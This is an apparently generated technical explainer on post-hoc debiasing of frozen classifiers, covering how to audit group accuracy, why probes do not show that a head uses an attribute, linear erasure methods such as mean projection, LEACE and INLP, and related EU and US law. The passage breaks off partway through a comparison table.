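# Post-hoc debiasing: erasing spurious attribute information from a trained classifier

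## What the method is meant to achieve

Post-hoc debiasing corrects a machine-learning classifier after training. It is used when the classifier relies on a property of its inputs that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's sex in a hiring screen or the background in a photograph of a bird. The method leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a small extra step, the erasure layer, which removes information about that property from the network's internal data before the network makes a decision.

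A classifier of this kind has two parts, an encoder g and a head h. The encoder, which holds nearly all the parameters, turns an input x into a long vector of numbers called the representation. The head turns the representation into a decision. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The full classifier computes h(g(x)). Adding an erasure layer r changes this to h(r(g(x))), while g stays frozen.

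The label is what the classifier is supposed to predict. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) call an attribute intrinsic to a class if it defines membership, as the shape of a digit does. An attribute is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data without defining it. A protected attribute is a property of a person, such as sex or race, that a decision should not depend on under law or policy. Attributes are often both spurious and protected, but not always. For example, the background of a bird photograph can be spurious but is not protected. Sex is a protected attribute that can carry real information about a diagnosis, since breast cancer affects very few men.

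### How training produces a shortcut

Most of the pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite both cases in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Ordinary training does not prevent reliance on such cues, because it adjusts the weights to make the average error small, and using flowers to recognise butterflies reduces that error.

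Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024) explain the mechanism with Bayes' rule in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*. For an input with a given attribute, the odds a well-trained classifier gives to one label over another are the product of two ratios. The first is how much better the input fits the one label than the other, given the attribute. The second is how much more common the one label is among training examples with that attribute. In balanced data the second ratio is 1. If 90% of the training examples with the attribute have one label and the rest have the other, it is 9. A photograph too blurred to show the bird fits both labels equally well, so the classifier still gives odds of nine to one, which are correct as long as the correlation holds.

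Repairing a classifier without changing its encoder makes sense only if the encoder has learned the right features as well as the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Their network was 73.8% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. So the encoder had learned the bird features nearly as well as it could have, but the head gave the background too much weight. But in artificial images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture of a car or truck, and where the digit predicted the label perfectly, the harder feature could not be recovered with high accuracy.

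### Why the owner may be unable to retrain

Retraining on better data or with a different objective is the obvious remedy, but Zhang and colleagues list three obstacles: the computation required, the industrial tests that a changed model has to pass again, and many users' lack of access to the model's parameters. According to Vitry and colleagues, practitioners usually have a deployed, frozen model and a held-out dataset, but not the original training pipeline and rarely any record of the attribute.

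Hospitals show how common the bought-in model is. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to a data brief from ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. In the survey behind Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, nearly four in five hospitals used models from the developer of their electronic records and 59% used models from third parties. Only 44% of those with predictive models had checked them for bias on their own data. (An erasure layer needs access to the representation, so a vendor who supplies nothing except the final answer rules it out too.)

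Certification is a further obstacle. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can make changes without a new application if the Food and Drug Administration authorised them in advance as part of the original one, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The agency's current guidance on such changes is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such rules also apply to an erasure layer, because it changes the device's output. An erasure layer is still attractive because it is a small change that a manufacturer can describe completely and test in isolation.

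### Groups, and what an average hides

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) call an example aligned if it follows the training correlation between attribute and label, and conflicting if it does not. Average accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right, so it depends on how common each group is in the test set. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, however small that group is.

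*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how far apart these two numbers can be by measuring both on several datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, was built for the purpose by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough birds on mismatched backgrounds to measure performance on them. The reported average weights each group by its share of the training set.

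Their other image dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and sex as the spurious attribute. It has 162,770 training images, 1,387 of them of blond men. The test set is also imbalanced, and Vitry and colleagues count 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. A worst-group figure on CelebA can therefore come from only 180 pictures, so differences of two or three points between methods mean little.

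Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. The average is barely affected by such a failure because the 56 waterbirds on land account for only about 1.2% of its weight. Checking accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the problem either, because the networks were at least 99.9% accurate there even in the worst group and failed only on new images.

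Their remedy, group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. By itself it left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, since a network that has fitted every training image has no poorly performing group left to improve. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, it raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, and lowered average accuracy by about one point. But it requires a full training run and an attribute label for every training example, which the owner of a frozen model tends not to have.

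Larger encoders have not solved the problem. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear head on frozen features from CLIP, a widely used model pretrained on images and text from the web. They tested it on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. The classifier was right 81.18% of the time overall and 38.71% in the worst group.

The standard text dataset is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with gender labels taken from the pronouns. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A simple word-counting classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so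 women were 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who searched with it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

### Three different aims

Someone who wants to "remove gender" from such a classifier may mean any of three things, and the literature often runs them together.

They may mean that the decision should stop depending on gender. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) call a model invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute leaves the prediction unchanged. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test. They removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and found that between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of model. The test covers only explicit gender words, and nobody can say how else a person's biography would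 have differed had they been of the other gender.

One aim may be to prevent anyone from reading gender from the representation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) treats erasure as removing the ability of a specific family of models to predict the attribute. For linear models the target is linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe (a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation) does better than a constant guess. LEACE, a linear erasure layer, reaches this target with the least change to the representation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, and that even a linear one may succeed among examples with the same label. Deleting the obvious words from the input achieves much less. After De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns, their models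 still guessed gender correctly for 65.5% to 68.2% of biographies, in a sample where chance was 50%.

Or they may mean that errors should fall equally on men and women. The usual formal version is equalized odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label. With two labels, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The surgeon classifier does not meet this criterion. A classifier can meet it and still have poor worst-group accuracy, because it can equalise its errors by getting worse for the group it used to classify most accurately.

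In practice, a method can meet one of these aims and miss another. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a CelebA classifier with group DRO and got 86.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training. Yet a probe on the same representation still distinguished men from women with 92.5% accuracy. This may not affect the classifier itself, and Deng and colleagues note that a readable attribute does not prove that the head uses it. But it matters to anyone who reuses the encoder. When Deng and colleagues trained a new head on the original skewed data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%.

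Hiding an attribute in the representation can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Parikh and colleagues trained models on a table of Dutch personal records, after removing half of the positive examples from the group that already had fewer of them. They then forced the representation to look the same in both groups. The best probe's score for predicting the group fell from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing, but the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Because the positive label was more common in one group, a representation with the same distribution in both has to misplace some people. Parikh and colleagues add that where a disease presents differently in two groups, forcing the representations to match can mean treating similar patients differently because of their group. The decision then depends on the attribute even though the representation hides it. Their models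 learned the matching during training, so the figures do not carry over to an erasure layer, but the conflict between hiding the attribute and equalizing error rates does.

The aim to pursue depends on who sees the classifier's decisions and who sees its representations. In a hiring screen, the decisions and errors matter, and a representation that reveals the attribute does little harm if nothing else ever uses it. The representation itself matters when a hospital shares it with other institutions. He and colleagues consider a hospital that releases chest X-ray data for detecting a collapsed lung, from which a recipient might work out which patients had a chest tube. An erasure layer changes the representation and affects decisions and errors only through the classifier's head, so the owner has to measure those effects separately.

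### A two-feature example

A representation of two numbers is enough to show the problem. The label y and the attribute z are each +1 or −1, equally often, and they agree in 90% of cases. The feature x1 is y plus noise and the feature x2 is z plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Only x1 contains direct evidence about the label. The feature x2 helps predict y only because z is correlated with y.

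Now fit a linear head by least squares, that is, choose the weights w1 and w2 that bring the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 as close as possible to y in mean squared error. Each feature has variance 2, half from the signal and half from the noise. The covariance of y and z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and so is that of x1 and x2. The weights then have to satisfy

2·w1 + 0.8·w2 = 1
0.8·w1 + 2·w2 = 0.8

which gives w1 = 0.405 and w2 = 0.238. Only the sign of the score decides the prediction, so we can divide by w1 and write the score as x1 + 0.588 x2. The classifier gives the attribute more than half the weight of the real evidence.

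In an aligned case with y = z = +1, the score has a mean of 1.588 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.588²) = 1.160, so its sign is correct 91.4% of the time. In a conflicting case the two signals partly cancel, the mean falls to 0.412, and the classifier is correct 63.9% of the time. With 90% aligned cases and 10% conflicting ones, the average accuracy is 88.7%.

A head that used only x1 would be 84.1% accurate in all four groups. Compared with the head trained on the skewed data, its accuracy would be 20 points higher in the worst group but 4.6 points lower on average, so training on that data does not favor it. Its decisions would ignore the attribute, though a probe could still recover x2 from the representation.

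## Auditing the classifier before changing it

Removing an attribute lowers accuracy if it carried real evidence, and has no benefit if the classifier never used it. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested eight debiasing methods on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of conflicting images. When 20% of the training images were conflicting, ordinary training reached 79.2% on a balanced test set. The best of the eight methods scored half a point higher, and four scored between 1 and 6 points lower. These methods retrain the network, so the figures do not carry over to an erasure layer, but they are a good reason to measure the problem before trying to fix it.

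To audit a classifier, its owner chooses the attributes to examine, collects held-out examples annotated with both the label and the attributes, tabulates accuracy by group, and then works out what causes any gap between groups.

### Choosing attributes and collecting examples

Law or policy determines some of the attributes to check, such as sex and race in a hiring screen. The rest are properties associated with the label in the classifier owner's data. The odds ratio is a convenient measure of this association. It is the odds of the label among examples with the attribute divided by the odds among examples without it, so a ratio of 1 means no association. In the two-feature example, where label and attribute agree 90% of the time, the ratio is 9 divided by 1/9, or 81. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026)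 recommend using odds ratios to decide which attributes to check first, and recalculating them for each hospital. Finding attributes that nobody has thought of requires other methods, such as the search through misclassified images that Vitry and colleagues propose.

The audit must use examples that the classifier did not see in training. If one person contributes several examples, they should all go in either the training set or the audit set, or the classifier may recognise the person. A random sample is a poor choice because it repeats the skew of the training data. If 95% of examples are aligned, a sample of 1,000 has only about 50 conflicting ones, and a classifier that used only the attribute would score 95%. It is better to search for conflicting examples until every group is large enough, then weight the groups by their real shares when computing the average.

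### Reading the table of groups

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained a network on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They set its threshold to give false alarms on 20% of the scans without the condition. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, their error rates translate into these group accuracies, with the number of test scans in brackets:

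| | White patients | Asian patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 77% (12,152) | 78% (2,461) | 71% (897) |
| No effusion | 79% (17,692) | 81% (3,189) | 84% (1,849) |

Accuracy is lowest for Black patients with an effusion and highest for Black patients without one. A classifier that uses an attribute as evidence for the label produces this kind of pattern, because it gains accuracy in the aligned groups and loses it in the conflicting ones. Effusions were less common among Black patients in this collection (33% of scans, against 41% for White patients), so a network that used race as evidence would predict fewer effusions for Black patients. If their scans were harder to read, accuracy would tend to be low for Black patients both with and without an effusion.

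But the pattern does not prove that the network used race. Black patients in CheXpert were also five to eight years younger on average, and age is correlated with disease. Glocker and colleagues therefore drew new test sets from the same scans, with equal numbers from each racial group and matching ages and disease rates. The differences in error rates between racial groups disappeared for the label "no finding" (a scan without disease). They remained for effusion, where the network found 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

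They also took a network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital, and tested it on the CheXpert scans. The differences were similar, which they took as a sign that the make-up of the test set was responsible. This argument is weak for effusion. Effusions were less common among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR too (16% of scans, against 27%), so both networks could have learned the same shortcut.

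Wrong labels are another possible cause. If doctors systematically missed a disease in one group, the labels would count a classifier's correct detections there as errors. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling can't correct this and that someone has to annotate the scans again. Scarce training data is hard to distinguish from a shortcut because the groups that conflict with the shortcut are by definition rare. Removing the attribute from the input, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with grey backgrounds on Waterbirds, can distinguish the two. If accuracy recovers, the classifier had learned enough about the group.

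### Why a probe is not enough

A probe that predicts an attribute well from a classifier's representation is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the classifier relies on that attribute, though audits commonly treat it as enough. Glocker and colleagues trained probes for race on several frozen encoders. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes on the disease network scored between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the racial group. Probes on an encoder trained only on ImageNet, and never on X-rays, scored between 0.77 and 0.79. Even probes on an encoder with random weights scored between 0.67 and 0.75. The ImageNet encoder cannot have learned race as a shortcut to disease, yet its probes predicted race almost as well as the disease network's.

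A probe can detect the attribute in a representation even when the classifier's head does not respond to it, because the probe learns its own weights. Among examples with the same label, let δ be the difference between the mean representations for the two attribute values. A linear head with weights w gives the two groups mean scores that differ by w·δ. A probe can succeed whenever δ is large compared with the noise, but the head responds to this difference only if w·δ is not zero.

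In the two-feature example, δ is (0, 2). The head trained on the skewed data has weights (1, 0.588), so the attribute moves its score by 1.18. A head with weights (1, 0) ignores the attribute. Both heads use the same representation, so the probe predicts the attribute with 88.7% accuracy in either case.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports, based on probes, that models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode age, race and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* makes this kind of claim testable by checking whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly a model encodes the attribute. The test requires a set of models that encode the attribute to different degrees, but the owner of a frozen classifier has only one model.

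### Testing whether the classifier uses the attribute

The most direct test, which De-Arteaga and colleagues ran on biographies, is to change the attribute in the input and count how many decisions change. The edit itself can change decisions, so the test needs a control. With bird photographs, an auditor can replace one water background with another and count how many decisions change. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the classifier uses the background. The test works only for attributes that occupy a definite part of the input, which rules out a patient's race in an X-ray.

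Otherwise the auditor can remove the attribute's direction from the representation and compare the outputs before and after. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) is a good template. It tests whether three networks that read electrical recordings of the brain use 63 features on five clinical tasks. Clinicians defined these features by hand, and one example is the power in a frequency band. A linear probe could recover the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature. The researchers then removed the feature with a simplified version of LEACE, left the rest of the network unchanged and measured the loss of accuracy on the task. Of the 847 combinations, the network used the feature in 648 and encoded it without detectable use in the other 199.

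Removing any direction can do some damage, so the study also removed random directions, directions fitted to shuffled feature values and directions fitted to pure noise. It counted a feature as used only if the loss was statistically reliable and larger than the loss from a random direction. An audit of a single classifier should include the same comparison.

Testing the classifier with its original head after removing the attribute measures what the deployed classifier uses, while refitting the head measures whether a classifier could do as well without the attribute. In both cases, if the attribute is correlated with the label, removing it also removes some evidence about the label, so a loss of accuracy can overstate how much the classifier relied on the attribute itself.

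### Encoding and use of 24 attributes in chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues applied a removal test to 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They tested six frozen encoders, 10 findings such as pneumonia, and 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from the patients' records. For each of the 1,440 combinations, they predicted the representation from the attribute by linear regression, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new linear head on what was left. They measured use of the attribute by the fall in AUROC for the finding.

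| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read from the representation contributed almost nothing, while heart failure, which was harder to read, contributed most. The odds ratio between attribute and finding predicted the falls in performance much better than the probe did, and accounted for about half of their variation. This would be expected if removing heart failure also removes visible signs of, say, fluid in the lungs. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an association and do not claim that the classifier relies on the diagnosis itself.

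Kim and colleagues then compared the classifier's use of an attribute with its unequal performance across racial groups. The AUROC for a finding differed by 0.069 on average between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. In the six encoders tested, removing race barely changed this gap, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings were in each group, which reached 20 percentage points, and to noisy estimates in the smaller groups. An auditor who had only the probe's score of 0.83 and the gap of 0.07 might well have blamed race and fitted an erasure layer that barely changed the gap.

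The study removed attribute information only linearly, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered representation, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear method. They also trained new heads, so an owner cannot infer from the results how an existing head behaves. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks patients across all thresholds, so error rates at the one threshold a hospital uses can change even when AUROC barely falls. An audit should compare those error rates directly.

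### How many examples a group needs

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n) on either side of p. Suppose a classifier gets 97 of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set right, which is 53.9%. The interval extends 7.3 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 61%. For the 9,767 women who are not blond, the same accuracy would have a margin of one point.

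Turning the formula around gives the number of examples needed in each group:

| Margin either way | Accuracy near 50% | Near 80% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 |

The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a classifier that gets 20 out of 20 right, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

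Comparing two methods takes more data than measuring one. If each method had its own sample of 180 men, a difference in accuracy would need to exceed about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance. Usually both methods classify the same images, which helps because the images on which they agree cancel out. Of the n images, let b be the number that only the first method gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The second method's accuracy minus the first's is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n.

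Suppose that the second method gets 106 of the 180 men right, nine more than the first, for a gain of 5 points. If it corrects 12 of the first method's errors and makes 3 new ones, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, so the improvement is probably real. If it corrects 27 and makes 18 new ones, the gain is still 5 points, but the interval runs from −2.3 to 12.3, and the second method may be no better. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so an auditor should keep each method's prediction for every image.

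Picking the worst group by its measured accuracy adds its own bias. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups of 100 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the four will be about 76% on average. Part of any reported worst-group gap is therefore due to chance, and that part grows as the groups get smaller.

Intersections of attributes are the first groups to have too little data, because each added attribute divides the groups again. CheXpert's test set has 38,240 scans, but only 897 show an effusion in a Black patient, which gives a margin of error of 3 points at 71% accuracy. About half of the scans of Black patients are of women. If the same is true of those with an effusion, about 440 are of women, and the margin is 4 points. Splitting those scans into three equal age bands leaves about 150 in each, with a margin of 7 points.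 The true margins are wider, because the 2,746 test scans of Black patients come from only 879 people, and scans of the same person are not independent. Five binary attributes and two labels make 64 groups, some of which will probably be empty. An auditor should decide in advance which intersections matter and collect examples for those.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. An annotated edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists these categories as data on a person's health, genes, race, ethnicity, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data that identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

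Article 4a contains an exception that allows sensitive personal data to be processed for bias work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, inserted the article in place of the former Article 10(5), which covered only the providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers the organisations that deploy those systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems, so a hospital that uses a bought-in classifier can rely on it. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text keeps that standard.

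Under these conditions, the owner must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work for the audit, and must record why. The owner must pseudonymise the data, restrict their re-use and strictly control access to them. No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to rule out sending patients' race to the vendor. The hospital would therefore have to run the audit itself. The owner must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later check may require new attribute labels and a new justification.

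Article 4a permits bias testing by deployers and on systems that are not high-risk, but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these requirements apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The owner of an older classifier should therefore ask whether adding an erasure layer counts as a substantial modification.

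In the United States, the main legal risk in employment lies in how the employer uses the attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and unjustified harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral (disparate impact). Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that, under the federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, a procedure that explicitly considers a protected attribute when making a decision is disparate treatment. The U.S. Code (2011) also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) concludes that weighting an exam differently by race would break this rule, and cites a federal appeals court that applied the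 rule to a city that had separated exam scores by race and sex.

A separate threshold for each group, a simple way to equalise error rates, therefore carries a high legal risk in hiring. An erasure layer carries less risk, because it applies the same map to everyone and does not need to know an applicant's race or sex. But the owner uses those attributes to fit the layer in order to change the results, and it is unsettled whether that counts as altering results "on the basis of" the attribute.

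Disparate-impact law, which has given employers a reason to audit, is changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The office argued, CBS News reported, that fear of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and the statute still prohibits disparate impact, according to the National Law Review. In July the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer cite the EEOC's 1979 guidelines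 to defend measures that take race or sex into account. In credit, a federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the equal credit opportunity regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Ignoring an audit can still create legal risk. Ogletree Deakins warns that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer whose table shows a large gap should therefore record what it concluded about the cause and why it chose its response.

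## Fitting a linear erasure layer

Once an audit has shown that a classifier relies on an attribute, its owner can fit a layer that removes the attribute from the representations. Fitting requires representations from the frozen encoder, each with an attribute label. The fitted layer is a fixed map r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix, c is a vector and x is now the representation, not the original input. The map should achieve linear guardedness. It should also move the representations as little as possible, because the head learned its weights on the unaltered ones.

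### Projecting out the difference of group means

The simplest method that works is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). It averages the representations separately for each of the two attribute values, then scales the difference between the averages to length 1 to get a vector w. It replaces every representation x with x − (w·x)w, which removes the component along w and gives the two groups the same mean.

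In a test on GloVe word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts close together, a linear probe could originally separate the 7,500 most "male" words from the 7,500 most "female" ones without error. After one mean projection, its accuracy was 50.6%.

Using means makes the method sensitive to outliers. A few extreme examples can pull a group's mean away from most of its members, and removing the difference between the means then leaves most of the two groups separated. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also describe a version that uses a multidimensional median, but they recommend the mean because the median takes too much computation for vectors of several hundred numbers.

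### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that representations are linearly guarded if and only if the group means are equal. The proof is short for a binary attribute. Let z be the attribute, equal to 0 or 1, and let p be the share of examples with z = 1. Let μ1, μ0 and μ be the mean representations of the examples with z = 1, the examples with z = 0, and the whole sample.

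**Equal means are the same as zero covariance.** The covariance of x and z, which we call a, is the mean of the product xz minus the product of the means. Since xz equals x when z = 1 and 0 otherwise, its mean is p·μ1. The overall mean is μ = p·μ1 + (1 − p)·μ0. So

a = p·μ1 − p·μ = p(1 − p)(μ1 − μ0)

and a is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

**With equal group means, no linear probe beats a constant guess.** A linear probe gives each example a score w·x + k, and a loss function measures how bad that score is for the true z. The usual loss functions (squared error, logistic loss, and the hinge loss of support vector machines) are convex, so for examples with the same z, the average loss is never below the loss at their average score. Replacing every score with the average for its z group therefore cannot raise the loss. If the group means are equal, the average scores are too, so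 the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the probe.

**With unequal means, some probe beats every constant.** Under squared error the best constant guess is p, and its loss is p(1 − p). Add a small correction ε·a·(x − μ) to the guess. With S for the covariance matrix of x, and a′ for a written as a row, the loss becomes

p(1 − p) − 2ε|a|² + ε²·a′Sa

For small enough ε, the decrease of 2ε|a|² is larger than the increase, so the probe does better than the constant. Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for the logistic loss.

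An affine layer changes the covariance with the binary attribute z from a to Pa, so it achieves linear guardedness if and only if Pa = 0.

"Better than a constant" refers here to loss, not accuracy. Suppose that 90% of one group score 1 and the rest −9, while 90% of the other group score −1 and the rest 9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on this score returns a constant. Yet a threshold at 0 separates the groups with 90% accuracy. This is the same outlier problem that mean projection has, and it affects every method that equalises means. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, which can differ from 0.5 for some linear scores even after a perfect erasure.

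### Iterative nullspace projection

Earlier researchers chose the directions by hand, for example the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed ten such directions from GloVe and found that a linear probe could still predict a word's gender association with 80.7% accuracy. Their alternative, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from labelled examples. It trains a linear probe for the attribute, projects out the probe's weight vector, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new probe can no longer predict the attribute. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%.

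They then applied INLP to the 393,423 biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset that were still online, and refitted the head afterwards. They represented the biographies in three ways: word counts, FastText word vectors, and the output of the language model BERT. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the differences between the true positive rates for men and women across the 28 occupations.

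| Representation | Probes removed | Accuracy on occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

This was the first good evidence that a projection after training could make a realistic classifier fairer. It halved the gap for BERT, at a cost of nearly six points of accuracy. The gap also became less closely tied to the share of women in each occupation, with the correlation falling from 0.883 to 0.470. (They trained each probe on a single, randomly chosen occupation, to hide gender within occupations as well as overall.)

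INLP needs so many rounds because a probe's weight vector usually isn't the direction that must be removed. In an example that Belrose and colleagues use for another purpose, f1 and z are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the representation consists of f1 and f2 = f1 + z. The best probe computes f2 − f1, which equals z, so its weights are (−1, 1). After INLP projects this direction out, only the sum f1 + f2 = 2·f1 + z remains, and thresholding it still predicts z correctly 75% of the time. A second round removes the sum too, leaving nothing. The group means differ only in f2, so mean projection deletes f2 and keeps all of f1.

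The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor guide to how widely a network spreads an attribute across its representation. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions in the word vectors. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, construct a case in which a single direction holds all the information about the attribute. In this case, a reversible change of coordinates raises INLP's count from one to two.

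The extra rounds also damage information unrelated to the attribute. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked up the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43. On one test, INLP raised the word vectors' match with human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of that gain came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender, since mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave 0.478 on average.

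### The adversarial version

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) optimized the projection directly in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They set up a game in which a linear probe minimizes its loss and a projection of fixed rank maximizes that loss. INLP optimizes only the probe. For squared error, they found an exact solution, which is to project out the covariance between representation and attribute. For a binary attribute, this is mean projection.

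They found no such formula for the logistic loss. The game is hard to solve because the projections of a given rank do not form a convex set, so they enlarged the set to include all mixtures of projections. Their method, RLACE (the R stands for "relaxed"), alternates gradient steps between the two players and returns to the enlarged set after each step.

They compared it with INLP on the biographies, using BERT representations that they had first compressed to 300 numbers:

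| Layer | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
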